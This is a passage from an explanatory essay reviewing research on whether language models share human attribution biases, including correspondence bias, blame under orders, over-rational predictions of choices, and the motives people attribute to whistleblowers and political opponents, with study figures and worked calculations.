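0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

After two people fail independently, it is

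0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 96%.

A sensible observer would therefore rely less on internal causes when both people fail. In comparisons of men from different racial and religious groups, all three models relied more on internal causes. When both people succeeded, Aya-Expanse-8B and Llama-3.3-70B also moved towards internal causes, while Qwen-32B moved towards external ones. Raj and colleagues designed these prompts to study social comparison, and mentioning a second person may change the answers for other reasons. Still, when both people failed, the models moved in the wrong direction, whatever the right starting point was.

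### Blame for people under orders

An order is a clear example of a situation that can explain behaviour. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) includes chains of command in a benchmark of 7,639 questions released in October 2026. In one scenario, a general orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the order both know that workers are cleaning one of the buildings. The platoon leader chooses that building anyway, and the strike injures the workers. The model has to rate each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

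Some of the scenarios come from research on attribution, and others from Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Two social psychology experts rated the scenarios independently, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

None of the 32 models agreed with the experts very closely. Grok-4.3 had the highest average agreement, giving the same rating as the experts 58% of the time. GPT-5-mini did best on responsibility, at 57%, compared with about 41% for always choosing the most common rating. Asking models to reason step by step raised average agreement across all models slightly, from 40.5% to 43.1%. With a prompt that told them to consider five factors, including whether the person acted voluntarily, average agreement was 41.9%.

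GPT-5-mini agreed with the experts about responsibility 46% of the time on the chain-of-command questions, compared with 62% for the Reddit stories. Much of that gap exists because the Reddit stories are easier to guess. Always choosing the most common rating would be right for about 51% of them but only about 35% of the chain-of-command questions.

The models' rankings of the people in a scenario are better evidence that they have trouble accounting for authority. GPT-5-mini's rankings of responsibility correlated with the experts' at 0.65 in scenarios where nobody was in charge of anybody else, but at 0.30 in chains of command. Grok-4.3's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.32. GPT-5-mini also agreed with the experts less about the responsibility of people who acted under pressure (59%) than of people who acted freely (70%), although its agreement about blame was about 56% in both cases. Yu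 and colleagues warn that these groups of questions differ in other ways too.

The figures don't show the direction of the errors. Correspondence bias would lead a model to overrate the soldier's responsibility, but a model that underrated it would also disagree with the experts. Researchers could find the direction by subtracting the experts' rating from the model's for each subordinate and checking whether the average difference is positive. Even then, the experts themselves might be too harsh on people who obey, as observers of Milgram's experiments tend to be.

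Yu and colleagues also tested whether five small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, internally represent facts such as whether someone acted freely. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For intention and obligation, the probes approached 90% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. Results for voluntariness varied more but were mostly above chance in the middle and later layers.

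A probe might find information that the model never uses. To check this, Yu and colleagues changed the model's internal state h just before it gave its rating:

h′ = h + ηαv.

Here v is the direction that the probe associates with, for example, acting voluntarily, α is the size of the push, and η is +1 to strengthen the signal or −1 to weaken it. If the model uses the information, strengthening the signal should raise the responsibility and blame it assigns, and weakening it should lower them. For intention and obligation, this happened on most questions in all five models, at two depths in the later half of the network. The same was true of voluntariness in all five models, but at fewer layers. These effects were also larger than those of random pushes of the same size.

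So even small models seem to register whether someone acted freely and adjust their judgments in the right direction. Jones and Harris's readers did too, but they still gave the situation too little weight. An experiment that tests only the direction of an effect can't show whether a model does the same.

### What agreement with people shows

Language models can judge people in a different way from humans even when their judgments closely agree. In Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues' *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, three OpenAI models assigned credit and blame in a fictional game show where two contestants try to lift a box. A contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, so a contestant with a strength of 5 who makes a 60% effort produces a force of 3. The pair succeed if their combined force is at least the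 weight of the box.

When two contestants produced the same force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder, and more blame to the stronger one, who had held back. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated both contestants about the same. People's ratings fitted a formula that combines effort with whether either contestant could have changed the outcome by trying more or less, while the models' ratings fitted force alone best. GPT-4's credit ratings still correlated at 0.90 with people's, because contestants who try harder usually produce more force as well. For blame, where the two ways of judging differed more, the correlation was only 0.46.

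These models judged people by their output and made little allowance for how hard it was to produce. This could lead to the error in the quiz experiment, where the questioner's role makes it easy to look knowledgeable. It could also make a model less likely than people to infer that someone is lazy, since it would pay less attention to effort. So a test on one task can't predict a model's bias on the other.

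Large projects that rerun published experiments on models have a similar problem if they count a replication as successful whenever the model's answers differ between conditions in the same direction as people's. In the Castro experiment, a perfectly rational model and a badly biased one could both pass this test, because an assigned essay can be evidence of its writer's attitude.

Matching a more complicated pattern doesn't solve this, because the ideal reader in Walker and colleagues' model also sees a smaller gap between writers of assigned essays. Matching the human average doesn't solve it either, because a language model could do that by giving the same rating every time, which would miss the disagreement among readers.

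Successful replications show that a model's answers depend on some of the same features of a situation as people's answers. This helps predict which way people will lean on average. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons about people as people do, and it does little to establish whether the model or people are right.

### An essay experiment that a model would not recognise

Rerunning the original Castro experiment would be a poor test because psychology textbooks have described it for decades. A model that recognises the experiment might repeat the textbook result, or it might avoid the error because textbooks describe it as an error. Either way, researchers would not learn how the model interprets an unfamiliar person's behaviour.

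A model may still recognise a test from its training data after the names and topic have been changed. Malberg and colleagues put new business details into designs from the psychology literature, but a model could still recognise the structure of those designs. They ask other researchers not to train models on the tests, but they can't enforce that. Yu and colleagues had models rewrite the Reddit posts and replace the names, but the original posts were public, so models may well have learned from them and from other users' verdicts.

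A better test would keep the logic of the essay experiment and change everything else. Suppose that a bakery draws lots to decide whether each apprentice bakes rye or wheat bread for a tasting. Half of the apprentices prefer each kind. Apprentices who draw the bread they prefer always bake it. Of those who draw the other kind, a share c bake it anyway and the rest quietly swap. Mina draws rye and bakes rye. By the same calculation as for the Castro essay, the probability that she prefers rye is

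P = 1 / (1 + c).

This is 62.5% if c is 0.6 and about 83% if c is 0.2.

If the prompt states the percentages, a capable model will recognise a probability exercise and calculate the answer. That would show it can apply Bayes' rule when asked, but it may not do so when it reads an ordinary story. The prompt could instead include a log of 40 earlier apprentices who drew rye, in which all 20 who preferred rye baked it, and so did 12 of the 20 who preferred wheat. Of the 32 who baked rye, 20 preferred it, which again gives 62.5%.

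The test could then ask for a decision instead of a probability. Suppose the model has to choose Mina's leaving present. A book on rye baking is worth 10 points to her if she prefers rye and nothing otherwise, while a general voucher is worth 7 points either way. The book is the better choice only if the probability that she prefers rye is above 70%. Given the log above, that probability is 62.5%, so the model should choose the voucher. A model that consistently chooses the book is reading too much into what Mina baked. If the same model gives the right probability when asked, it can do the calculation but doesn't apply it when acting on someone's behalf.

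The test would need extra conditions to rule out other explanations. A model might simply tend to choose specific presents, so the test should include a version where c is 0.2, which makes the book the right choice, and one where Mina's own preference is written in the log, which makes the choice easy. It would also need the version with a question about pressure instead of preference, and people's answers to the same prompts. Researchers could run the original Castro experiment alongside the bakery version, with the same probabilities, to estimate how much recognizing the experiment changes a model's answers.

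The quiz experiment is also easy to disguise. Two neighbours draw lots, and the winner names three local shops for the other to locate. The other gets one right, which the prompt gives as the usual score. The model then judges which of them knows the town better. The lots decided who could choose familiar shops, and the score was ordinary, so neither neighbour is more likely to know the town better. If a model favours the one who chose the shops, and still does when the neighbours swap names and places in the story, it is making the same mistake as the observers in 1977.

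## Do language models expect people to act on their attitudes and interests?

A language model can over-attribute behaviour to character without naming a trait. Suppose researchers describe a thousand people to a model and ask what each would do. Its answers might depend more on people's attitudes, and less on their circumstances, than real behaviour does. No single answer would look biased, but across the thousand the model would be making the same kind of mistake as the readers of the Castro essays.

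Researchers can look for this with a regression, a calculation that estimates how much each feature of a person contributes to what they do:

behaviour = a × attitudes + c × circumstances + everything else.

A model that gives attitudes too much weight (a too high) or circumstances too little (c too low) has a statistical form of correspondence bias. A model could also understate the effect of everything else, including moods, accidents and unrecorded facts about a person. The people it simulates would then be too predictable, even if the balance between attitudes and circumstances were right.

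Most of the relevant studies use simulated respondents, which are language models that researchers tell to answer or act as a described person would. These studies show how a model imitates people, which may differ from how it explains their behavior.

### Attitudes, friends and false claims

The most direct test is *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, February 2026), which used three online surveys that asked people whether they believed certain false claims and whether they would share them. The surveys covered 486 Americans on public health (including the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals), 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. They also recorded people's demographics, their attitudes and habits (such as political leaning, trust in science and use of social media), and their personal networks (whom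 they talk to, what those people are like and how well they know one another).

Choi and colleagues gave these profiles to models including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-V3 and the open model Olmo 3.1, and told them to answer as the person described. The researchers asked about belief and sharing in separate prompts, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other. They then averaged the models' answers and ran the same regressions on the human and simulated data.

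| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief with sharing, people | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
| Correlation of belief with sharing, simulated | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |
| Variation in belief that profiles explain, people | 6.9% | 10.2% | 22.8% |
| Variation in belief that profiles explain, simulated | 83.1% | 75.9% | 74.0% |
| Variation in sharing that profiles explain, people | 19.1% | 20.5% | 4.2% |
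| Variation in sharing that profiles explain, simulated | 86.2% | 75.2% | 58.0% |

People sometimes share a claim they doubt because it is entertaining or shows whose side they are on, but respondents simulated by language models mostly share claims they believe.

To find out which features mattered, Choi and colleagues removed one group of features at a time and calculated how much of the explained variation disappeared:

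weight = 1 − R²(without the group) / R²(with everything),

where R² is the proportion of variation that the features explain. In the human data, attitudes and networks both carried substantial weight in all three surveys. In the simulated data, attitudes and habits dominated, and removing networks made little or no difference. The human weights are imprecise, because the profiles explained so little of what people said in the first place. A network is also not purely a circumstance, since people partly choose their friends. Still, this is close to what correspondence bias would look like in a survey.

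The simulated answers predicted real individuals' answers only modestly, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.32 for belief. For sharing political claims in South Korea, the correlation was 0.02, even though the profiles explained 58% of the variation in the simulated answers. The simulated answers therefore linked profiles to sharing political rumours in a consistent way, but those links were almost useless for predicting who would share them.

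### Is it only missing noise?

Real people misread questions, click the wrong button and change their minds. Simulated respondents do this less, and Choi and colleagues removed more randomness by averaging across models. Random error lowers both correlations and explained variation, so both could be higher in simulated data than in human data even if the model represents people accurately.

But random error can't account for the whole gap. Suppose that people answer exactly as simulated respondents do, with random error on top. In the health survey, the error would have to reduce the explained variation in belief from 83.1% to 6.9%. Only 6.9/83.1, or 8.3%, of the variation in people's answers could then be anything but error. For sharing, the figure would be 19.1/86.2, or 22.2%. Answers that random could hardly agree with each other. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the correlation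 between belief and sharing should be about

0.925 × √(0.083 × 0.222) ≈ 0.13.

The actual correlation was 0.606. The same rough calculation predicts 0.18 for climate and 0.11 for politics, where the actual correlations were 0.418 and 0.342. So a lot of what influences people's answers is not random, and the profiles don't capture it.

High explained variation isn't necessarily a mistake either, because a simulated respondent has only the profile to go on, and even a careful guess would follow it closely. It would be a mistake for the answer to change too much when the profile changes. Choi and colleagues checked for this by putting human and simulated answers into one regression and estimating how much steeper each relationship was in the simulated data. The biggest differences involved trust in science, political leaning and use of social media, which generally had more weight in the simulated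 answers. Random error in people's answers doesn't explain these differences, because it doesn't flatten the relationships on average. It doesn't explain the neglect of networks either, because it lowers both R² figures in the formula for weight by about the same proportion.

Newer models have a similar problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, November 2026) gave models the demographics, party and ideology of real Americans and had them answer political surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 3.2 times as much variation in the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as in the people's own answers. The ratio was 3.2 to 4.3 for Google's Gemma 4 and 7.6 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took only one of the three surveys. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

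Bang and colleagues also tried to add variety by making the output more random, giving each simulated person a life story, or telling the model that real people hold mixed views. With Qwen3.8, this weakened the links between opinions on different issues, but mainly by making each simulated person's answers unreliable. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8.1% of the time, while these simulated people did so 14.9% to 18.1% of the time.

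It worked better to give each simulated person lasting differences from their party, such as being somewhat more conservative on climate than others who share their politics. Hobbies and daily routines worked less well. The simulated people therefore seem to have lacked lasting individual differences rather than randomness. But most of the differences that helped were also attitudes. The study is good evidence that models stereotype people by party, but much weaker evidence that they neglect circumstances.

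### Does the prompt put attitudes first?

Models may rely on whatever the prompt mentions. Listing someone's politics and trust in science in a profile can lead a model to use them, and Choi and colleagues told the models to answer only from the profile. The order of the profile doesn't seem to matter, because results were similar whether the person's network came first or last. They were also similar when summary figures, such as the average political leaning of a person's contacts, replaced the full list of contacts.

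Simulated people can also overreact to circumstances. Bang and colleagues used simulated people to repeat an experiment in which participants read a news story, for example about crime or health care, and then said how much the government should spend on various things. The stories shifted real people's answers on the story's topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for people simulated by Qwen3.8 and 0.45 for those simulated by Gemma 4. If the models had shown correspondence bias, we would expect their simulated people to react less than real people did.

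Models' own choices also depend heavily on circumstances. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as, for example, a treat rather than a routine replacement. People shift in the same direction. According to the theory the researchers tested, this is because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both changes, so the models probably reach the same result in a different way.

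Models therefore do take circumstances into account, but they seem to overestimate the effect of causes obviously linked to the outcome, such as a party label or an alarming news story, and neglect less obvious ones, such as whether someone's friends know each other. People have a somewhat similar tendency to overrate whichever cause an experimenter asks about. In practice, this would often lead models to give too much weight to attitudes, because descriptions of people usually include more about their views than about their current circumstances.

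### Do models learn this from text?

Choi and colleagues searched both training text and the models' reasoning for the source of the pattern. They collected more than 42,000 pieces of the models' written reasoning, had three language models list the features each piece relied on, and kept only the features all three listed. Political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and features of personal networks came up much less. This fits the regressions, although a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

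The researchers used OLMoTrace to search the Olmo models' training data for phrases such as "trust in science and misinformation". They found 187 passages that linked a feature of the profiles to misinformation. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy appeared often, and many passages gave the direction of the link, for instance that people with more of some quality believe fewer false claims.

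This evidence is only suggestive. The search was for passages that link trust in science to misinformation, so it was bound to find some, and the tool returns at most ten results per search. The search also covered only Olmo's training data, while the simulated answers were averaged across models from several companies. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the text caused the pattern.

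The textual explanation is still plausible, because a model could learn an exaggerated theory from true statements. People who write that distrust of science goes with belief in misinformation are usually right, but they may not add that a whole profile, distrust included, explains only 7% of the differences between people. A model trained on text that often repeats the claim but rarely gives the figure could learn that the relationship exists but overestimate its strength. Researchers could test this by training two copies of an open model, one without such passages, and comparing how much weight each gives to trust in science.

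### Predicting gambles and reading choices

Text may also lead models to overestimate how well people pursue their interests. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models to predict people's choices and to infer people's preferences from their choices.

The predictions concerned gambles. Someone might have to choose between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability:

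expected value = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

A 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 on average, so a person who maximizes expected value takes it over a certain $40. Many people would prefer the $40. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems like this, each answered by at least 15 people.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that option. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with what people chose. Of Meta's Llama 3 models, the larger one predicted more rational choices. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with expected value, compared with 0.57 for the smaller one. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were closer to what humans do.

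Part of the gap arises because GPT-4o gave a single answer to each problem, while people split to varying degrees. But asking the models what proportion of people would choose each option gave similar results. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but still not much like people's, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely.

For inferences in the other direction, Liu and colleagues used a psychology experiment with 47 choices between groups of candies. The task was to rank the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular candy, X. The standard rational model is the noisy rationality that engineers often assume:

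P(option j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + …],

where U is the total value of the candies in an option. Suppose someone takes X when they could have had both A and B, which are worth 1 each. If X is also worth 1, the chance of this is e/(e + e²), or about 27%. If X is worth 3, the chance is about 73%. So the choice is good evidence that the person really likes X. A second version replaced the candies with electric shocks, where choosing one shock over two says much less.

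GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. People's ranking for candies correlated at 0.98 with the rational model. So both people and the models interpret people's choices as rational, even though people's choices between gambles often aren't. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people expect each other to act, rather than how they actually act.

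That is a good explanation, but the two tasks differ in more than direction. Inferring people's tastes from the candy they choose may be perfectly accurate, and nobody knew what the choosers really liked. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict the same gambles. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people expected others to lean the same way on risk as they did, but less strongly. GPT-4o's predictions may therefore assume more rationality than people's predictions of each other do.

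These models date from 2024, and newer ones vary. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), models and people estimated the likely results of 121 games. GPT-5 had difficulty matching people's estimates when these differed from the results of perfect play. The older o3 was better at adjusting to what people meant by "reasonable" play.

Observers who expect people to be rational can make a similar mistake to observers who ignore people's circumstances. Both treat an action as a direct expression of what someone wants, and leave too little room for habit, confusion or the way the question was worded. The two tendencies are still different, since a gamble has hardly any circumstances for an observer to ignore.

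### Opinions are easier to simulate than choices

If models have learned more about what people say than about what they do, they should be better at simulating opinions than choices. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, found this pattern in a benchmark of 45 models and 20 datasets. Each model predicted how a group of people would divide between the possible answers to a question. The score compares the model's error with that of a guess that every answer is equally common:

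score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of the even guess).

The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Suppose that 70% of people would flip a switch to save five lives at the cost of two, and 30% would not. The even guess has an error of 0.2. A model that predicts 90% and 10% has the same error, so it scores zero even though it correctly predicts what the majority would do. A model can therefore lose much of its score by predicting more agreement among people than there is.

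The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The models did best on surveys of opinions, attitudes and self-descriptions, and worse on risky gambles and moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence of a gap between values and actions in simulated people. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the choices were mostly hypothetical, and someone's answer to a moral dilemma on a screen is also a statement. The datasets also cover different subjects. A better test would compare what the same people say and do about the same thing. Researchers would test a model's own statements against its choices in the same way.

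Reasoning for longer made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.5, and the score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning poorly matches the quick judgments people often make. That explanation would fit the models' very rational predictions about gambles.

Post-training had a larger effect. Assistants scored up to 40 points higher than the pretrained models they came from on questions where people mostly agree, but lower on those where people are most divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training rewarding a model for finding one good answer instead of reproducing a range of answers. Training on people's recorded choices preserved more of the disagreement. Some of the missing variety in simulated people may therefore come from training models to be assistants, and not from the text they learned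 from.

### Do simulated people stay interested for too long?

Assistant training might also make simulated people too engaged. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, June 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for their adult child, and 793 of them paid. At several points in 374 of the conversations, Chen gave Claude the parent's profile and the real conversation so far, and asked it to write the parent's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

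Parents who never bought resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. They considered a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The difference was especially large after a sales pitch, when simulated parents considered buying 75% of the time and real ones 45%. A simulator from another company, DeepSeek, gave similar results.

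Chen emphasises that the simulator was much less accurate for non-buyers than for buyers. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because the simulator had no information about who would eventually pay. Even a perfect forecaster without that information would understate the resistance of people who didn't buy and overstate the resistance of those who did. But the simulator understated buyers' resistance too, at 13.6% in simulated messages compared with 16.0% in real ones, so the simulated parents were too willing overall.

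Chen attributes this to assistant training, which rewards helpful, engaged replies and includes few examples of people losing interest. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare assistants with purely pretrained models. When Chen simply told Claude that parents may be bored, impatient or busy, its simulated parents were about as close to buying as real ones on average. The gap between buyers and non-buyers remained, but this may just be because the simulator still couldn't predict who would pay.

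It is also unclear whether these parents were responding to circumstances. "Busy" might mean that a parent had no time, or it might be a polite refusal, which Chen notes is common in this setting. If it was a refusal, the simulator was wrong about what the parent wanted, not about how much circumstances mattered.

Simulated people sometimes object more often than real people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had newer models write the user's reply. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Users simulated by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna objected after 27.1% of each. Those simulated by Claude Opus 5.5, on a smaller sample, objected after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. A general habit of agreeing, learned in post-training,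 would not produce these results.

GPT-6 Luna's objections depended much more than real users' on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim, GPT-6 Luna objected 58% of the time if another model judged the claim incorrect and 16% of the time if it judged the claim correct. Real users objected 12% and 7% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the argument, while GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong. Huang didn't plan this comparison in advance, and it relies on language models to judge who was right. But it suggests that GPT-6 Luna played people as better informed and less attached to their opinions than they are.

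## What motives do language models attribute to people, political opponents included?

In a direct comparison from September 2026, language models attributed better motives to a whistleblower than people did, even though models learn from text in which people write a lot about each other's bad motives. The evidence on whether models attribute bad motives to political opponents is more mixed.

### Why would a physician report fraud?

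In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a scenario that 867 people had judged in earlier research. Dr Bauer learns that a colleague, a hospital physician, is billing a health insurer for services that patients never received. Depending on the version, Bauer keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper. Each person read one version and rated Bauer's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales. The motives were duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and hostility, meaning a wish to harm a colleague.

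Each prompt had the model answer as a German of a specified age and gender. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller of two samples, which had 125 people.

| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
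| Hostility | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.49 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.73 | −3.07 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |

People thought a physician who reported the fraud was a better person with a stronger sense of duty. They didn't think the physician cared more about helping others, and they suspected more hostility. Every model attributed a stronger wish to help to the physician, and three of the five attributed less hostility. The human estimate for the wish to help is uncertain by about half a point either way, but even the smallest increase among the models falls outside that range.

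The models weren't charitable in every respect, though. Across all four versions, they rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did. Reporting the fraud raised the models' ratings by 2.13 points on average, which is 2.14 more than it raised people's, and Bauer reports it in three of the four versions. If g is the difference between models and people when Bauer keeps quiet, then

g + ¾ × 2.14 ≈ 1.13,

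so g is about −0.5. The models therefore seem to have seen less wish to help in the silent physician than people did. This is a rough calculation, because it assumes that the larger human sample reacted to the reporting in the same way as the smaller one. The same calculation for hostility suggests that the models saw less of it whether or not Bauer spoke up.

One explanation is that the models attribute good motives to good acts. People seem more willing to believe that someone can do the right thing partly to hurt a colleague. They also judged Bauer more harshly for hostility than most of the models did. Each extra point of hostility went with a drop of 0.13 to 0.15 points in people's ratings of moral character, compared with a change of between −0.07 and +0.01 in most models. That comparison is less certain because many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale. Depending on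 the model, 45% to 71% of the simulated respondents gave the maximum rating on all three questions about duty.

Dr Bauer is fictional, so the experiment shows that the models disagreed with people but not who was right, and the models' more charitable reading could be the more accurate one. The models were also playing people, and they might judge Bauer differently without a role. The details of the role had little effect, however. The two human samples differed in average age by nearly 16 years, and an age difference of that size changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points. Wu and Dreher don't claim to know why the models were more charitable, and list training text, post-training and different use of the scale as possible causes. None of the five models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

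### Agreeing on character while disagreeing on motives

An ordinary correlation of average ratings would have missed most of this. In the smaller sample, each model's average ratings of Bauer's character across the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the physician who went to the newspaper no higher than the one who kept quiet. A high correlation is also easy to get with only four averages to compare.

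Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but not whether they have the same level or spread. If people rate four acts at 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model rates them at 1, 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model rates the worst act two points lower than people do and the best act one point higher.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts a 2023 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues later compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*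 (2026). The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. The pattern for Dr Bauer was similar, with the models attributing more kindness to speaking up than people did, and probably less to keeping quiet.

Grizzard's team also found that one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the average human ratings took 57 values. Averaging may explain some of the difference, because the mean of many people's ratings can fall between whole numbers. Still, a model that gives the same score to acts that people judge differently can't be using all the information that people use.

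### How people see their opponents

People may be more suspicious when they judge the other side in a conflict than when they judge someone like Dr Bauer, who is nobody's opponent. Lee Ross, one of the psychologists behind the quiz experiment, and Andrew Ward traced much of this suspicion to naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it really is. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross said that people who believe this are continually disappointed, because everyone else turns out to be wrong at least some of the time.

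In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross (1995) predicted that people who know about a disagreement would overestimate it, because they think their opponents' beliefs simply follow from their politics. Naive realism might seem to have the opposite effect, since people expect others to see what they see.

To test this, Robinson and colleagues asked Stanford students about the death of Michael Griffith, a young black man. A car hit him in 1986 as he fled from a group of white men in Howard Beach, New York. The students included 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 people in the political middle. They rated how true various statements about the case were, and guessed how liberals and conservatives would rate them. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (most hostile to the victim) to 100 (most hostile to the attackers).

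Liberals averaged 63.2 and conservatives 54.2, a gap of about 9 points. Liberals guessed that the gap was 36.5 points, conservatives guessed 36.0, and students in the middle guessed 40.8. Most of the error came from underestimating the conservative average. Even conservatives guessed that their own side averaged 36.8.

The samples were small, and people didn't overestimate every disagreement. In a companion study on abortion, both sides slightly underestimated how much they disagreed about possible benefits of restricting it. But those students also thought politics had influenced them less than it had influenced others. On a scale from 1 to 7, opponents of abortion rated the influence of politics at 2.2 for their own views, 4.4 for their side's and 5.1 for the other side's.

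The guesses from the middle matter most for language models. People with no side exaggerated the gap just as partisans did, so a model could learn the mistake even from writing that is careful to be neutral. If only partisans had exaggerated it, a model might avoid the mistake by learning from both sides and taking neither.

People are also wrong about who their opponents are. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to various groups. On average, people thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were. They thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. People were more accurate about their own party, but Democrats still overestimated the share of typically Democratic groups in their party by 214% on average.

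Ahler and Sood explain this by the way stereotypes form. A characteristic c comes to stand for a group g when the ratio

P(c | g) / P(c | not g)

is high. The ratio can be high even if the characteristic is rare. If 2% of Republicans and 1% of everyone else earned over $250,000, Republicans would be twice as likely as others to be rich, but 98% of them would not be. People seem to remember the contrast and forget how few Republicans it describes. A model could easily make the same mistake, since writers mention what distinguishes a group more often than what is common in it.

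People who followed political news closely were more wrong than others about seven of the eight groups, though this doesn't prove that the news misled them. If such people also write more about politics, their views of these groups would be overrepresented in the training text.

### Love, hate and payment for accuracy

Motive-attribution asymmetry is about why the other side acts, as well as what it believes. Waytz and colleagues asked Americans, Israelis and Palestinians how much each side in their conflict acted out of love for its own members and how much out of hatred of the other side. The scales differed between countries, so the figures in this table are best compared within a row.

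| People answering | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three samples attributed more love than hate to their own side and more hate than love to the other, although Palestinians attributed the two almost equally to their own side. Waytz and colleagues found no sign that the pattern differed between Democrats and Republicans.

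Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the asymmetry again in two American samples of more than 600 people each, from 2018 and 2019. They resurveyed most of the 2019 sample three months later and got the same result. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but didn't judge their own party's motives more kindly.

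In another experiment by Waytz and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans attributed less hate and more love to the other party when they could earn money by being accurate. They rated the other party at 4.35 for hate, compared with 5.27 among unpaid participants, and at 4.70 for love, compared with 3.89. They were also a little more optimistic about resolving the conflict. So at least some of the hostility in people's ordinary answers doesn't reflect their best guess about the other side. But there is no independent record of a party's motives, so people who wanted to be accurate may have given the answer they thought the other party would give about itself.

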